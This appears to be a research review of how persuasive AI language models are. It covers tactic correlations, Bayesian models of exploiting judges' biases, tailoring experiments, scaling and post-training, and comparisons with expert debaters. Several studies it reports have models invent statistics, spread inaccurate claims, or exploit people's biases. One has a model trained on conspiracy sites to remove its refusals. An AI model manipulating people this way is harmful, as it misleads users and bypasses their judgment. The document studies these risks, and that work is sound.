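In the policy conversations, people were less likely to move toward Gemini's side when it appealed to their fear or guilt, and more likely to when it disparaged an out-group or raised doubts about other people or institutions. These correlations don't establish what effect the tactics had, because Gemini, like the chatbots that sold books, chose its tactics while responding to each person.

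Suppose half of the users are open to persuasion and half are resistant. Without an appeal to fear, 50% of the open users and 10% of the resistant ones switch sides. An appeal to fear adds 10 percentage points in both groups, but the model mostly uses it when someone pushes back, so 10% of open users and 60% of resistant ones hear it. Out of 100 users, 35 hear the appeal and 9 of them switch, or 26%. Of the other 65, between 24 and 25 switch, or 38%. The appeal therefore seems to lower the chance of switching by 12 points, although it raises that chance by 10 points for everyone who hears it.

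Researchers could correct for this if they knew how resistant each person was at each moment, but a rating taken before the conversation measures only part of that. Longer conversations also give a model more chances to use a tactic and more time to persuade by other means. Akbulut and colleagues tested many correlations without adjusting for the number of tests, so some may be due to chance.

Labeling errors make the correlations even less reliable. The model that labeled the policy conversations was right 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% on a set made up mostly of difficult ones. It agreed with experts on such cases only slightly more often than chance would predict, and the experts agreed with ordinary readers no more often than chance.

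### What a test of one bias would need

Testing whether a tactic works requires randomly assigning who sees it and keeping the rest of the message the same. De Freitas and colleagues did this with their fixed goodbye messages, but they used only one wording per tactic, so the results may reflect that wording rather than the tactic in general. It is harder to test which bias a tactic exploits, because the same sentence can exploit several biases at once.

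The prosecutor's problem can test base-rate neglect. A chatbot tells every participant that 30% of defendants are guilty, and that a test came back "guilty", as it does for all guilty defendants and 65% of innocent ones. A coin flip decides whether the chatbot ends by repeating the 30% figure or by emphasizing the test result. Both endings have the same length and add no facts, and the experimenter uses several wordings of each. A Bayesian puts the probability of guilt at 40% after either ending, while a judge with an alpha of 0.5 puts it at 50%.

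If beliefs are higher after the second ending, people may be neglecting the base rate or overrating the test. Repeating the experiment with a prior of 50% would distinguish these explanations. Base-rate neglect has no effect at even odds, so the gap between the endings should disappear if that is the cause. If people are overrating the test, beliefs should still be higher after the second ending.

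A further stage could instruct the model to win convictions and let it choose the ending. How often it chose the second ending would measure its propensity to use it, and the randomized stage would already have measured how well that ending works. If the second ending raised convictions by 10 points and the model chose it 80% of the time instead of half the time, the model's choices would raise convictions by 3 points.

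## How much does a sender gain from knowing the individual?

Suppose the prosecutor's cases go to many judges. Half of them are Bayesian, and half are conservative with a lambda of 0.5, so they move only halfway from the prior to the correct posterior. A Bayesian judge convicts when the correct posterior reaches 0.5, and a conservative one when it reaches 0.7. If the prosecutor knows which kind of judge he faces, he can design a separate investigation for each kind. Bayesian judges then convict 60% of the defendants they see and conservative judges convict 43%, which is 51% overall.

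If the prosecutor can't tell the judges apart, he has to use the same investigation for all of them. An investigation designed to produce a posterior of 0.5 persuades only the Bayesians, so the conviction rate is 30%. One designed to produce a posterior of 0.7 persuades everyone and raises the rate to 43%, and no mixture of the two does better. Knowing each judge's type would therefore increase his conviction rate by almost 9 percentage points.

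The gain depends on how the other half of the judges differ from the Bayesians. (The last column uses unrounded rates.)

| The other half of the judges | Conviction rate if he knows each judge's type | Conviction rate with one investigation for all | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative (lambda 0.5) | 51.4% | 42.9% | 8.6 pp |
| Slightly conservative (lambda 0.9) | 58.7% | 57.4% | 1.3 pp |
| Very conservative (lambda 0.2) | 30% | 30% | 0 pp |
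| Underweight both prior and evidence (alpha 0.5, beta 0.5) | 60% | 60% | 0 pp |
| Bayesian, but convict only at 0.75 | 50% | 40% | 10 pp |

The very conservative judges differ most from the Bayesians, but the sender gains nothing from identifying them because no single investigation can persuade them. The judges who underweight both the prior and the evidence hold different beliefs from the Bayesians but convict after the same results. Tailoring helps the sender only when people differ in ways that change the best message. The last row shows that this difference need not be a bias, since two judges who update identically may still need different evidence because they want different things.

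### Learning a receiver's bias from her decisions

A sender who meets the same person many times can work out her type from her actions. In the model of Pan and colleagues, a sender faces one receiver over T rounds. Her lambda is fixed, but he doesn't know it. In each round he announces a signaling scheme, a new case comes up, and she acts on the message. He knows her prior and payoffs and sees her actions, but he can't see her beliefs. His regret is the total payoff he loses compared with a sender who knew her lambda from the start.

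The prosecutor loses much more by overestimating the judge's lambda than by underestimating it. Suppose her lambda is 0.7, so the best conviction rate he can get is 51%. If he guesses 0.65, he makes the evidence slightly stronger than necessary and still gets a conviction rate of 49%. If he guesses 0.75, a "guilty" result brings her belief to just under 49%, and she acquits everyone. Pan and colleagues compare this to a shop that doesn't know what a customer will pay. A price slightly too low loses the shop a little money, while a price slightly too high loses the sale.

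Their safe exploration algorithm therefore approaches the true lambda from below, in small steps:

1. Start with the range of lambdas at which persuasion is possible (2/7 to 1 for the prosecutor) and a step size of 1/2.
2. Guess a lambda one step above the bottom of the range, and use the scheme that would be best for that lambda. Repeat it until a "guilty" result comes up, because every judge acquits after "innocent" and her decision reveals nothing.
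3. If she convicts, her lambda is at least as high as the guess. Raise the guess by one step and try again.
4. If she acquits, her lambda lies between the last two guesses. Make this the new range, square the step size and return to step 2. Do the same if the next guess would pass the top of the range, which then runs from the last successful guess to the top.
5. Once the range is no longer than 1/T, use the scheme for the bottom of the range in all remaining rounds.

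For a judge with a lambda of 0.7, the search goes as follows.

| Step size | Guesses after which she convicts | Guess after which she acquits | New range for lambda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | None | 0.79 | 0.29–0.79 |
| 1/4 | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.54–0.79 |
| 1/16 | 0.60, 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.66–0.72 |
| 1/256 | Ten guesses from 0.665 to 0.700 | 0.704 | 0.700–0.704 |

This takes about 34 cases on average. The prosecutor loses about four convictions from the four failed guesses and less than half a conviction from the 13 successful ones combined.

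In each pass, the step size is roughly the square of the range's length. A range of length L therefore allows about 1/L successful guesses, and each loses at most an amount proportional to L. The total loss per pass, including the one failure, stays below a fixed limit however fine the search becomes. Since the step size is squared every time, few passes are enough, and total regret grows as log log T. A prosecutor who plans for a million cases instead of a thousand needs only one more pass.

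The obvious alternative is to halve the range each time by guessing its middle. Finding lambda to within a millionth takes 20 guesses this way, and about half of them would typically fail, while safe exploration fails at most six times. The regret from halving grows as log T. Pan and colleagues prove that no method's regret can grow more slowly than log log T, and they extend the algorithm to problems with any finite number of states and actions.

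In this model, a sender with a long relationship gains little from knowing the receiver's type in advance. But the result comes from proofs and a simulation, with no human participants. It assumes the judge knows every scheme, keeps the same lambda throughout and decides each case on its own. A judge who noticed the pattern could acquit on purpose for a while, which would teach the prosecutor to bring stronger evidence. A chatbot that talks to someone once has few decisions to learn from, so it must rely on whatever its operator already knows about the person.

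### Debates with and without personal data

Two of the researchers who ran the book-selling experiment had earlier tested whether personal data help a model win arguments. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. They randomly assigned each person a side and an opponent, either another participant or GPT-4, a model now more than three years old. In half of the 600 debates, the opponent could see the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

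Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. The table shows how much each kind of opponent raised the odds of higher agreement with the opponent's side, compared with a human opponent who had no personal data about the participant.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
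| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

The 81.2% compares GPT-4 with personal data to a human without it, so it combines the effect of the data with the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4. It is easy to misread as the gain from tailoring alone. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), for example, cites it as the advantage over a persuader without personal data and as part of a consensus that personalization is decisive.

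The gain from the data alone is the difference between the two GPT-4 groups. The original paper reported this difference as statistically significant, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, withdrew that claim in September after finding a calculation error. The data raised the odds of higher agreement by an estimated 48.7%, with a confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6%. If half of the participants would end above some level of agreement when GPT-4 lacks the data, about 60% would when it has the data, with an interval from 49% to 69%.

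Salvi and colleagues found no meaningful difference in GPT-4's writing style between debates with the data and those without. They suspect that GPT-4 raised different issues when it had the data, but they did not test this. The humans had only three or four minutes for each stage of the debate, which may explain why the data didn't help them.

### Tailoring and invented statistics

In *Tailored Truths*, Timm, Talele and Haimes (2025) tested tailoring and fabricated statistics separately and together. Their 33 participants each had four debates with GPT-4o-mini, a small, inexpensive model, and read two fixed arguments. Few people have firm views on the topics used, such as limits on space tourism. For the tailored debates, the model received the participant's age, gender, profession, education, country and scores from a short personality test.

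| Debate | Average shift toward the model's side (7-point scale) | Share who moved toward it |
|---|---|---|
| No special strategy | 0.78 | 43% |
| Statistics, invented if necessary | 0.82 | 44% |
| Tailored to the person | 0.48 | 34% |
| Both | 1.15 | 51% |

Tailoring alone seemed to make the model less persuasive, while combining it with statistics seemed to make the model more persuasive. However, the margin of error is about 0.46 points for each average shift and about 17 percentage points for each share, so chance could easily have produced this ranking.

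The combined version also had a planning stage, which the other versions lacked. One copy of the model suggested how to approach the person, a second produced statistics to match, and a third wrote the final text. This planning might have improved the arguments by itself. Still, the transcripts suggest why tailoring and evidence could work better together. With personal data alone, the model used much of its reply to empathize and restate the person's opinion, which left less room for facts. With statistics alone, it sometimes chose facts that were unlikely to matter to the person. For example, it told one supporter of climate disclosure rules how much the rules would cost corporations.

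### Political messages

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test. GPT-4 argued against each participant's position in two experiments, one on immigration with 1,862 Americans and one on school education with 1,819. It used a generic message, a message tailored to the person's traits and beliefs, a six-turn conversation in which it argued directly, or a six-turn "motivational interview" that encouraged people to find their own reasons to change.

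The messages and conversations generally shifted attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and the tailored message did no better than the generic one. Argyle and colleagues estimate that they could have detected a difference larger than about 1.5 points. The motivational interview was often the weakest of the four and had no clear effect on immigration attitudes.

They also had a model summarize the main argument of every message in one sentence. The tailored and generic messages differed in presentation but made largely the same main arguments, so the experiment is a clean test of presentation. This similarity may also explain the result, because knowing the person hardly changes the message if GPT-4 would choose nearly the same argument for everyone.

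### Newer tests

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) reports two donation experiments with a comparison that the earlier studies lacked. The 658 Americans in the first experiment and 642 in the second saw six short posts for cancer charities and could divide a 10-cent bonus between themselves and the charities. People wrote some of the posts and GPT-4.5 wrote the others. Some posts were generic, some matched the reader's age group, gender, politics and religiosity, and some matched a person who differed from the reader on all four.

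In the first experiment, correctly tailored posts raised no more money than generic ones, and wrongly tailored posts raised less. In the second, the average correctly tailored post received 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for a generic post and 11.0% for a wrongly tailored one. The gain was about a quarter of a cent per post. These figures combine posts by people and by GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5's posts were the same in both experiments, but the second used new human writers, who wrote for people like themselves. Better human tailoring may therefore account for part of the change.

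In the second experiment, readers rated GPT-4.5's tailored and generic posts about equally persuasive, at 4.93 and 4.94 on a seven-point scale, and rated its wrongly tailored posts lower, at 4.55. A model that often guesses wrong about its readers could therefore be less persuasive than one that doesn't tailor its posts, although real errors would seldom be as large as these complete mismatches.

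An ideal sender can't lose by learning more about a receiver, because he can always ignore what he learns. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, therefore argues that researchers should ask which kind of tailoring helps and by how much. But a real model may tailor its message because it was instructed to, even when a generic message would work better.

Some newer systems respond to a person's state during the conversation instead of a fixed profile. In Wei, Qu and colleagues' *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), 24 people wore a virtual reality headset while GPT-4 Turbo argued against their opinions. In half of the conversations, the model received their heart rate and pupil size after each turn. In that half, people moved 0.57 points further toward the model's side on a seven-point scale than in the other half (confidence interval 0.06 to 1.07). They moved at least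 one point toward it in 53% of these conversations, compared with 26% of the others.

This is the largest apparent gain from personal data in the newer tests, but it may not come from knowing the individual. The model that received the readings was also instructed to infer the person's state and adapt its tone, while the other version had neither the readings nor these instructions. The model with the readings also asked fewer questions, with a question mark in 68% of its replies compared with 92% for the other version. A more assertive style might have worked on anyone. Wei and colleagues could separate these explanations by giving the model the same instructions with another person's readings.

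*Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?* (Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues, 2026) matched arguments for transgender rights to each person's moral values. Support rose by 0.09 to 0.29 standard deviations compared with no conversation. No group talked to a model without the matching, so the experiment doesn't measure what the matching added.

### Why the results differ

Most of these experiments gave the model demographic data, which probably predict little about how someone updates. In the opening example, the prosecutor should use the weaker investigation only if he is more than 71% sure that a judge is Bayesian. Suppose he learns each judge's age, and 60% of younger judges are Bayesian compared with 40% of older ones. He should still use the stronger investigation for everyone, so he gains nothing from knowing their ages. If 80% of younger judges and 20% of older ones were Bayesian, he would gain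 2.6 points, less than a third of what he would gain from knowing whether each judge is Bayesian.

Other background data may have the same weakness. In Geng and Guan's experiment, having taken a statistics course did not predict how naive people were about persuaders. None of the experiments above gave the model a direct measure of how a participant responds to evidence.

Demographic data can still reveal something about a person's values and starting opinions, but here too the measured gains from using it are mostly small. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, found no gain from tailoring political messages to demographic traits. They regard this as a lower limit on the possible gain, since they tested one model and one way of prompting it. *Tailored to you* (2026) notes that in the later study of 76,977 people by Hackenburg and colleagues, personalization had a small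 effect compared with other ways to make a model more persuasive.

The comparison groups also received partly tailored messages. Argyle and colleagues' generic message opposed the reader's position. In *Tailored Truths*, even the model with no special strategy received the person's initial rating and a short statement of their opinion, then answered their arguments in every round. A profile can add only information that the model doesn't already have from these sources.

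It is less clear how much this live adaptation helps. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that conversations with a chatbot raised support for an immigration policy by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. But a chat differs from a 30-to-60-second video in many other ways, and Argyle and colleagues found no advantage for conversations over a single written message.

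Personal data may have been more useful in Salvi and colleagues' debates because people argued for assigned sides. They often typed views that were not their own, so GPT-4 could learn less about them from the conversation than a chatbot normally would, and the profile was its main source of information. Debating also tended to strengthen people's support for their assigned side, except when GPT-4 had their personal data.

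The topics matter too. GPT-4 with personal data was clearly more persuasive than humans on topics where opinions were weak or moderate, but its advantage could be due to chance on topics where opinions were strong. Argyle and colleagues studied two of the most divisive issues in American politics. If a campaign on such an issue already has a good generic argument, adding a demographic profile would probably gain it less than two points.

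## Does persuasive advantage grow with model scale?

A sender who gains little from a profile of the receiver may gain more from a better language model. A larger model has more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) or used more compute (arithmetic operations) in training. Newer models also tend to be more capable in general, for many reasons besides size. Developers can also post-train a model of any size specifically to persuade. Size, general capability and post-training have had different effects in experiments.

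In theory, extra skill helps a sender only up to the Bayesian benchmark. A clumsy prosecutor whose investigation returns "guilty" for only one-seventh of innocent defendants convicts 40% of all defendants, while a skilled one reaches the benchmark of 60%. Beyond that, a more capable sender gains only by exploiting the judge's errors.

### Larger models writing single messages

In April and May 2024, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested the effect of model size on its own (*Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models*, 2024). They had 24 models write 720 messages of about 200 words on ten US policy issues. Each of the 25,982 American participants read one of these messages, a human-written one, or nothing, and then gave their opinion. The researchers gave every open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) the same additional training,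 so that differences in later training would not obscure the effect of size. They also included two leading commercial models of the time, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo.

*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that a model of average size, with 38 billion parameters, moved readers by 5.8 percentage points. The effect rose by 1.26 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of the parameter count, or about 2.9 points for every tenfold increase in size. Returns therefore diminish quickly, since going from 7 to 70 billion parameters adds as much as going from 70 to 700 billion. Neither commercial model was clearly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, and no model was clearly more persuasive than the human writers.

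The larger models' advantage seems to have come from a basic ability to write legible messages that stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. The researchers scored each message on these three criteria, and once they adjusted for the score, model size no longer had a clear effect. Length, readability, and moral or emotional language did not reliably predict persuasiveness.

Suppose a clear, relevant message moves readers by 8 points and any other message has no effect. A small model that writes such messages half the time averages 4 points, a larger one that does so 95% of the time averages 7.6, and one that always does averages 8. In this example, persuasiveness rises with size even though every model's clear, relevant messages are equally persuasive. The commercial models already had perfect scores, so on this account making them larger would not make them more persuasive.

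This explanation is plausible but not certain. The researchers had not planned the analysis in advance. Clarity and size rose together, so their effects are hard to separate with 24 models. The researchers also did not train the models to persuade.

### Size and training in conversations

A conversation gives a model more room to use its abilities than a 200-word message does. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025) reports the largest experiment on this question. Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 UK adults each talk with one of 19 models, which argued for one of 707 political positions. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved people about 3 to 3.6 points further than a written message by the same model.

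Across all the models, a tenfold increase in training compute was associated with a gain of 1.6 points (95% interval 1.1 to 2.1). Among open models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way, the gain was 1.8 points. The curve has the same shape as in the single-message study, with an equal gain for each tenfold increase.

The pattern did not hold among models that companies had post-trained with their own undisclosed methods. For these models, the gain per tenfold increase in compute was 0.3 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 1.9. Grok 3 used an estimated 12 times as much compute as the March 2025 version of GPT-4o but moved people by 9.1 points, compared with 11.8 for GPT-4o. An August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which differed from the March version only in its post-training, moved them by 8.6 points.

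| Change | Gain in persuasive effect | Effect before the change |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the compute of the leading models (predicted) | 1.6 pp | 10.6 pp |
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o | 3.5 pp | 8.6 pp |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, open models | 2.3 pp | 7.3 pp |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, companies' models | 0.6 pp | 9.8 pp |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence | 2.3 pp | 8.3 pp |
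| Personalization | 0.4 pp | 8.5 pp |

The 3.5-point gain for GPT-4o comes from a direct statistical comparison, so it differs slightly from the gap between the two averages. At 1.6 points per tenfold increase in compute, a developer would need about 160 times as much compute to match that gain.

### Training a model to persuade

The reward model in the table picks the most promising of at least 12 candidate replies. Hackenburg and colleagues built it from 56,283 conversations. Their other method, training models to imitate persuasive dialogues, raised the effect by only 0.3 points, which could be due to chance.

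Hackenburg and colleagues report in an earlier version of the paper that the reward model raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B from about 6 to 9 points. This made the small model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The paper's abstract puts the largest gain from post-training at 51%, about the size of this increase.

The method probably helped the companies' models less because their candidate replies were more alike. If the effects of 12 replies follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, always choosing the best one gains about 1.6 points over the average reply. If the standard deviation is 0.3 points, the gain is only 0.5. The reward model also chose among replies written under the same prompt, so choosing across prompts might produce a larger gain.

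Inexpensive post-training makes persuasive power depend less on access to the largest models. Kobi Hackenburg told the University of Oxford (2025) that very small, widely available models can become as persuasive as massive proprietary ones. This holds for the 2024 version of GPT-4o, but the best company models in the same experiments were still a few points ahead of the small models.

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, from October 2026, reports nearly the opposite pattern for two kinds of training. Its 835 American participants read short texts on ten political issues. The researchers first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on conspiracy websites, because it still refused some requests to write persuasively. They then trained it to imitate persuasive arguments. Finally, they used preference optimization, which trained it on pairs of arguments in which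 one had persuaded people more than the other.

| Text | Average change in agreement (points on the study's scale) |
|---|---|
| Neutral text | 0.056 |
| Model trained on conspiracy websites | 0.103 |
| The same model, then trained on persuasive arguments | 0.178 |
| The same model, then trained on pairs of arguments | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |

Here imitation helped (an effect of 0.30 standard deviations), and the later training on pairs added nothing measurable. In the Levers study, imitation added little, but selecting replies with a reward model helped. The two results may be compatible because the models started from different places. A model just trained on conspiracy websites probably writes poor arguments, so imitating good ones may have restored the basic clarity that mattered in the single-message study, whereas the models in the Levers study could already hold a conversation. The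 pairs also came from the same dataset as the arguments the model had just imitated, so they may have taught it little new.

The new study is much weaker evidence than the Levers study. It was not preregistered, and the effect of training depended on readers' initial opinions, which violated an assumption of the main analysis. GPT-4 did no better than a neutral text, even though the researchers prompted it to persuade and gave it each reader's profile. That result is hard to reconcile with larger experiments, so the texts or the measure may have put GPT-4 at a disadvantage.

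### Facts, psychology and personal data

The prompt that called for facts and evidence worked best of the eight in the Levers study. Its average effect was 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic request to be as persuasive as possible, a gain of 27%. The next-best prompt gained 1.4 points.

Two well-known psychological strategies did worse than the bare request: moral reframing, which ties a position to the listener's moral values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic questions and personal stories. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that such strategies may work less well when a model uses them, for example because people find models less empathetic. The result doesn't show that the strategies fail when humans use them.

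Personalization added 0.4 points on average (0.2 to 0.6) and never more than 1 point. The researchers tried three methods. They put the person's initial rating and reasons in the prompt, trained models on dialogues that included nine demographic and political facts about each person, and gave the same information to the reward model. Their sample was large enough to detect a gain that the smaller tailoring experiments would have missed. The small gain suggests that people mostly respond to the same arguments, so tailoring arguments to a person's profile helps little.

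### How much does the number of claims explain?

Hackenburg and colleagues found that prompts and models that produced more fact-checkable claims generally persuaded more. Each additional claim in a conversation was associated with 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in effects between experimental conditions, and 75% among models that companies had post-trained. These percentages describe differences between models, prompts and training methods, not why one person changes their mind and another doesn't.

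The number of claims explains some of the gains much better than others. The prompt to use facts led the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to make more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts. The reward model added only 1.15 claims per conversation to the open models. At 0.3 points per claim, that accounts for about 0.35 of its 2.3-point gain. Most of the gain must have come from something else, perhaps from choosing better claims or stating them more clearly.

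When models made more claims, a larger share of them was usually false. Hackenburg and colleagues had a model with web search rate the claims, after checking that its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of all the claims as more accurate than inaccurate. For the March version of GPT-4o, the share was 62% under the prompt to use facts and 78% under the other prompts.

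If conversations contained roughly 10 claims without the prompt and 25 with it, the prompt raised the number of accurate claims per conversation from about 8 to 16 and the number of inaccurate ones from about 2 to 10.

Larger models were not always more accurate. Among the open models with the same training, the larger ones' claims were more accurate. But in one of the experiments, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about the same as for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The post-training that made GPT-4o more persuasive also lowered its share of accurate claims by 12.5 percentage points.

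Hackenburg and colleagues do not conclude that the false claims caused the extra persuasion. Once they accounted for the total number of claims, they found no sign that a larger number of inaccurate claims made the models more persuasive. They also found that Llama 3.1 405B was no more persuasive when told to use fabricated information than when given the standard prompt to use facts. This test is weak, though, because the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

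The researchers also estimated the effect a sender could achieve by combining the best model, prompt, post-training and personalization. It was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition, and about 26 points among people who had initially disagreed. Such a system would make 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30%, or nearly seven, would be inaccurate, compared with about one inaccurate claim in the average condition.

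### Newer models against campaign advertisements

The Levers study ended in May 2025. Chen and colleagues tested newer models in August and November of that year, with 19,145 participants in two experiments. The issues were a $15 minimum wage and lower college tuition for immigrants in the US illegally. The table shows how much each model raised the share of people who took its side, compared with people who received no persuasive message.

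| Persuader | Tuition, August | Minimum wage, August | Tuition, November | Minimum wage, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, then 4.5 | 22.4 pp | 15.9 pp | 19.3 pp | 16.7 pp |
| GPT-4.1, then GPT-5 | 19.0 pp | 11.7 pp | 15.8 pp | 14.5 pp |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, then Gemini 3 | 20.9 pp | 14.1 pp | 15.2 pp | 13.6 pp |
| Grok 4 both times | 18.8 pp | 12.7 pp | 12.0 pp | 10.7 pp |
| Campaign video | 13.5 pp | 5.9 pp | – | – |

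Every model did better than the campaign video. The comparison is more reliable for tuition than for the minimum wage, because a technical fault replaced the minimum wage video with a blank page. For that video's effect, Chen and colleagues used a result from an earlier study, adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants.

The columns for August and November are not directly comparable, because in August the models argued for lower tuition and against the higher minimum wage whatever the participant thought, while in November they argued against each participant's own view. Grok 4 was tested both times, so it can be used as a rough baseline. On both issues, the newer versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini led Grok 4 by more than the older versions had. On the minimum wage, for example, Claude's lead grew from 3.2 to 6.0 points.

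This is weak evidence that newer models persuade better, because all of these comparisons depend on Grok 4's results. If Grok 4 did poorly in November by chance, or is worse at arguing for the sides added that month, every other model would seem to have improved.

Chen and colleagues tested the Levers study's prompt to provide facts and found no overall advantage. For tuition in August, the prompt produced an effect of 19.6 points, compared with 21.0 for a plain request to persuade. Across both issues in November, it raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. The best prompt for one model can work poorly for another, and the 27% gain in the Levers study does not necessarily carry over to newer models.

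A language model also rated 4,790 conversations for ten strategies. The use of explicit sources and numbers had almost no relationship with how much people changed their views. Calls to action, such as suggesting that someone sign a petition, had the strongest positive relationship. Neither result shows cause and effect, since a model may suggest a petition because the person already agrees. The rating for sources measures how prominently a model cites evidence, not how many claims it makes, so these results weaken but don't refute the case that making more claims is what persuades people.

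### Models against expert humans

Comparing a model with a short video doesn't show how it would do against a skilled person in the same conversation. In four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues compared six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, with human persuaders. The 6,923 participants had 18,978 conversations in total and were not told whether their partner was human. The researchers prompted the models to provide information when arguing about policy.

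| Human persuaders | Preparation | Human effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| 56 elite debaters | 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 16 hours of paid research, 7 hours of practice | 9.7 pp | 4.1 pp |
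| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the positions they expected to argue most persuasively. The best persuader in each expert group could win £1,000. None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders exceeded the average for AI.

Coached debaters could practice against the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their conversations had moved people, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. They became only about 1 point more persuasive, which could be due to chance.

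AI had an even larger lead in raising money. In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. The 18 canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. They increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with a conversation on another topic, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. Claude was prompted to explain what a donation would achieve, so part of its lead may reflect a good strategy that the canvassers could also have used.

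The format favored the models in some ways. All conversations took place in text, so canvassers couldn't use voice or facial expression. The software also prevented people from pasting prepared answers or typing while they waited for a reply.

In these results, AI's effect on policy views was about 13 points. The Levers study found 10.6 for leading models in 2025 and estimated 15.9 for the best combination. The issues and prompts differed too much for these figures to show how persuasiveness has changed over time. Earlier studies had found smaller advantages or none. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a meta-analysis of seven studies from 2023 to 2025 in which AI was about as persuasive as people on average, with large differences by model, format and topic.

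None of these experiments tested a model released after May 2026. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, writes that it is "surprisingly difficult to know" how persuasive AI was in September 2026, or even three months earlier. General capability has grown quickly since the experiments ended, but it is risky to assume that persuasiveness has kept pace, because size and persuasion are only weakly related among companies' models.

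### Holding AI to human speed and length

In another test from the expert comparison, which points to the source of AI's lead, Hackenburg and colleagues limited some of the models to the length and speed of the debaters' writing.

| Persuader | Words per reply | Time per reply | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | 9.7 pp |
| AI with limits | 55 | 92 seconds | 9.7 pp |
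| AI without limits | 294 | Under 1 second | 13.9 pp |

With the limits in place, AI tied with the coached debaters (the 95% interval for the difference was −1.7 to 1.6 points). The models' conversations averaged between six and seven exchanges with or without the limits, so the extra persuasion did not come from longer conversations.

Multiplying words by exchanges gives about 350 words per conversation for AI with limits and 1,900 for AI without them. AI with limits achieved 9.7 points, and the roughly 1,550 extra words from AI without limits added only 4.2.

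The limits also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. People's ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they learned each fell by almost 12 points. Ratings for enjoyment and feeling understood fell about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

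But the comparison with the debaters doesn't fit this pattern well. Coaching raised their claims per conversation by 1.6, or 54%, which implies a total of only about 4.6. They matched the limited AI's persuasiveness with fewer than half as many claims. Debaters may choose their claims better or connect them more convincingly, so AI's strength seems to come from the number of claims it makes rather than how persuasive each one is.

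Confident wording doesn't explain AI's lead in the expert comparison, where AI used fewer words of complete certainty than the human persuaders did. Such words had seemed to account for part of Claude's advantage in the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues.

### Is the advantage evidence, speed or bias?

AI outperformed the debaters because it writes faster. A person who needs 95 seconds to write 54 words cannot match a model that writes 294 words in less than a second. Speed does not explain why listeners respond to the extra words, though. They may be learning relevant facts or giving the extra claims more weight than they deserve.

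Some of people's response to persuasion is what Bayes' rule would predict. The gap between AI and human persuaders was larger among people who knew less about an issue (7.0 points) than among those who knew more (5.4 points), as expected if the models were telling people things they didn't know. Making more claims also increases the chance that one of them matters to the listener.

Suppose each claim has a 9% chance of changing a given person's mind. Then 68% of people would hear at least one claim that persuades them if the model makes 12 claims, and 97% would if it makes 37. This 43% relative increase matches the rise from 9.7 to 13.9 points when the limits were removed. A personal profile would add little for a model that makes this many claims, because it can try most of the good arguments on everyone. Hackenburg and colleagues mention this possibility, but also note that each claim might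 add a little persuasion, or that people might treat a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case.

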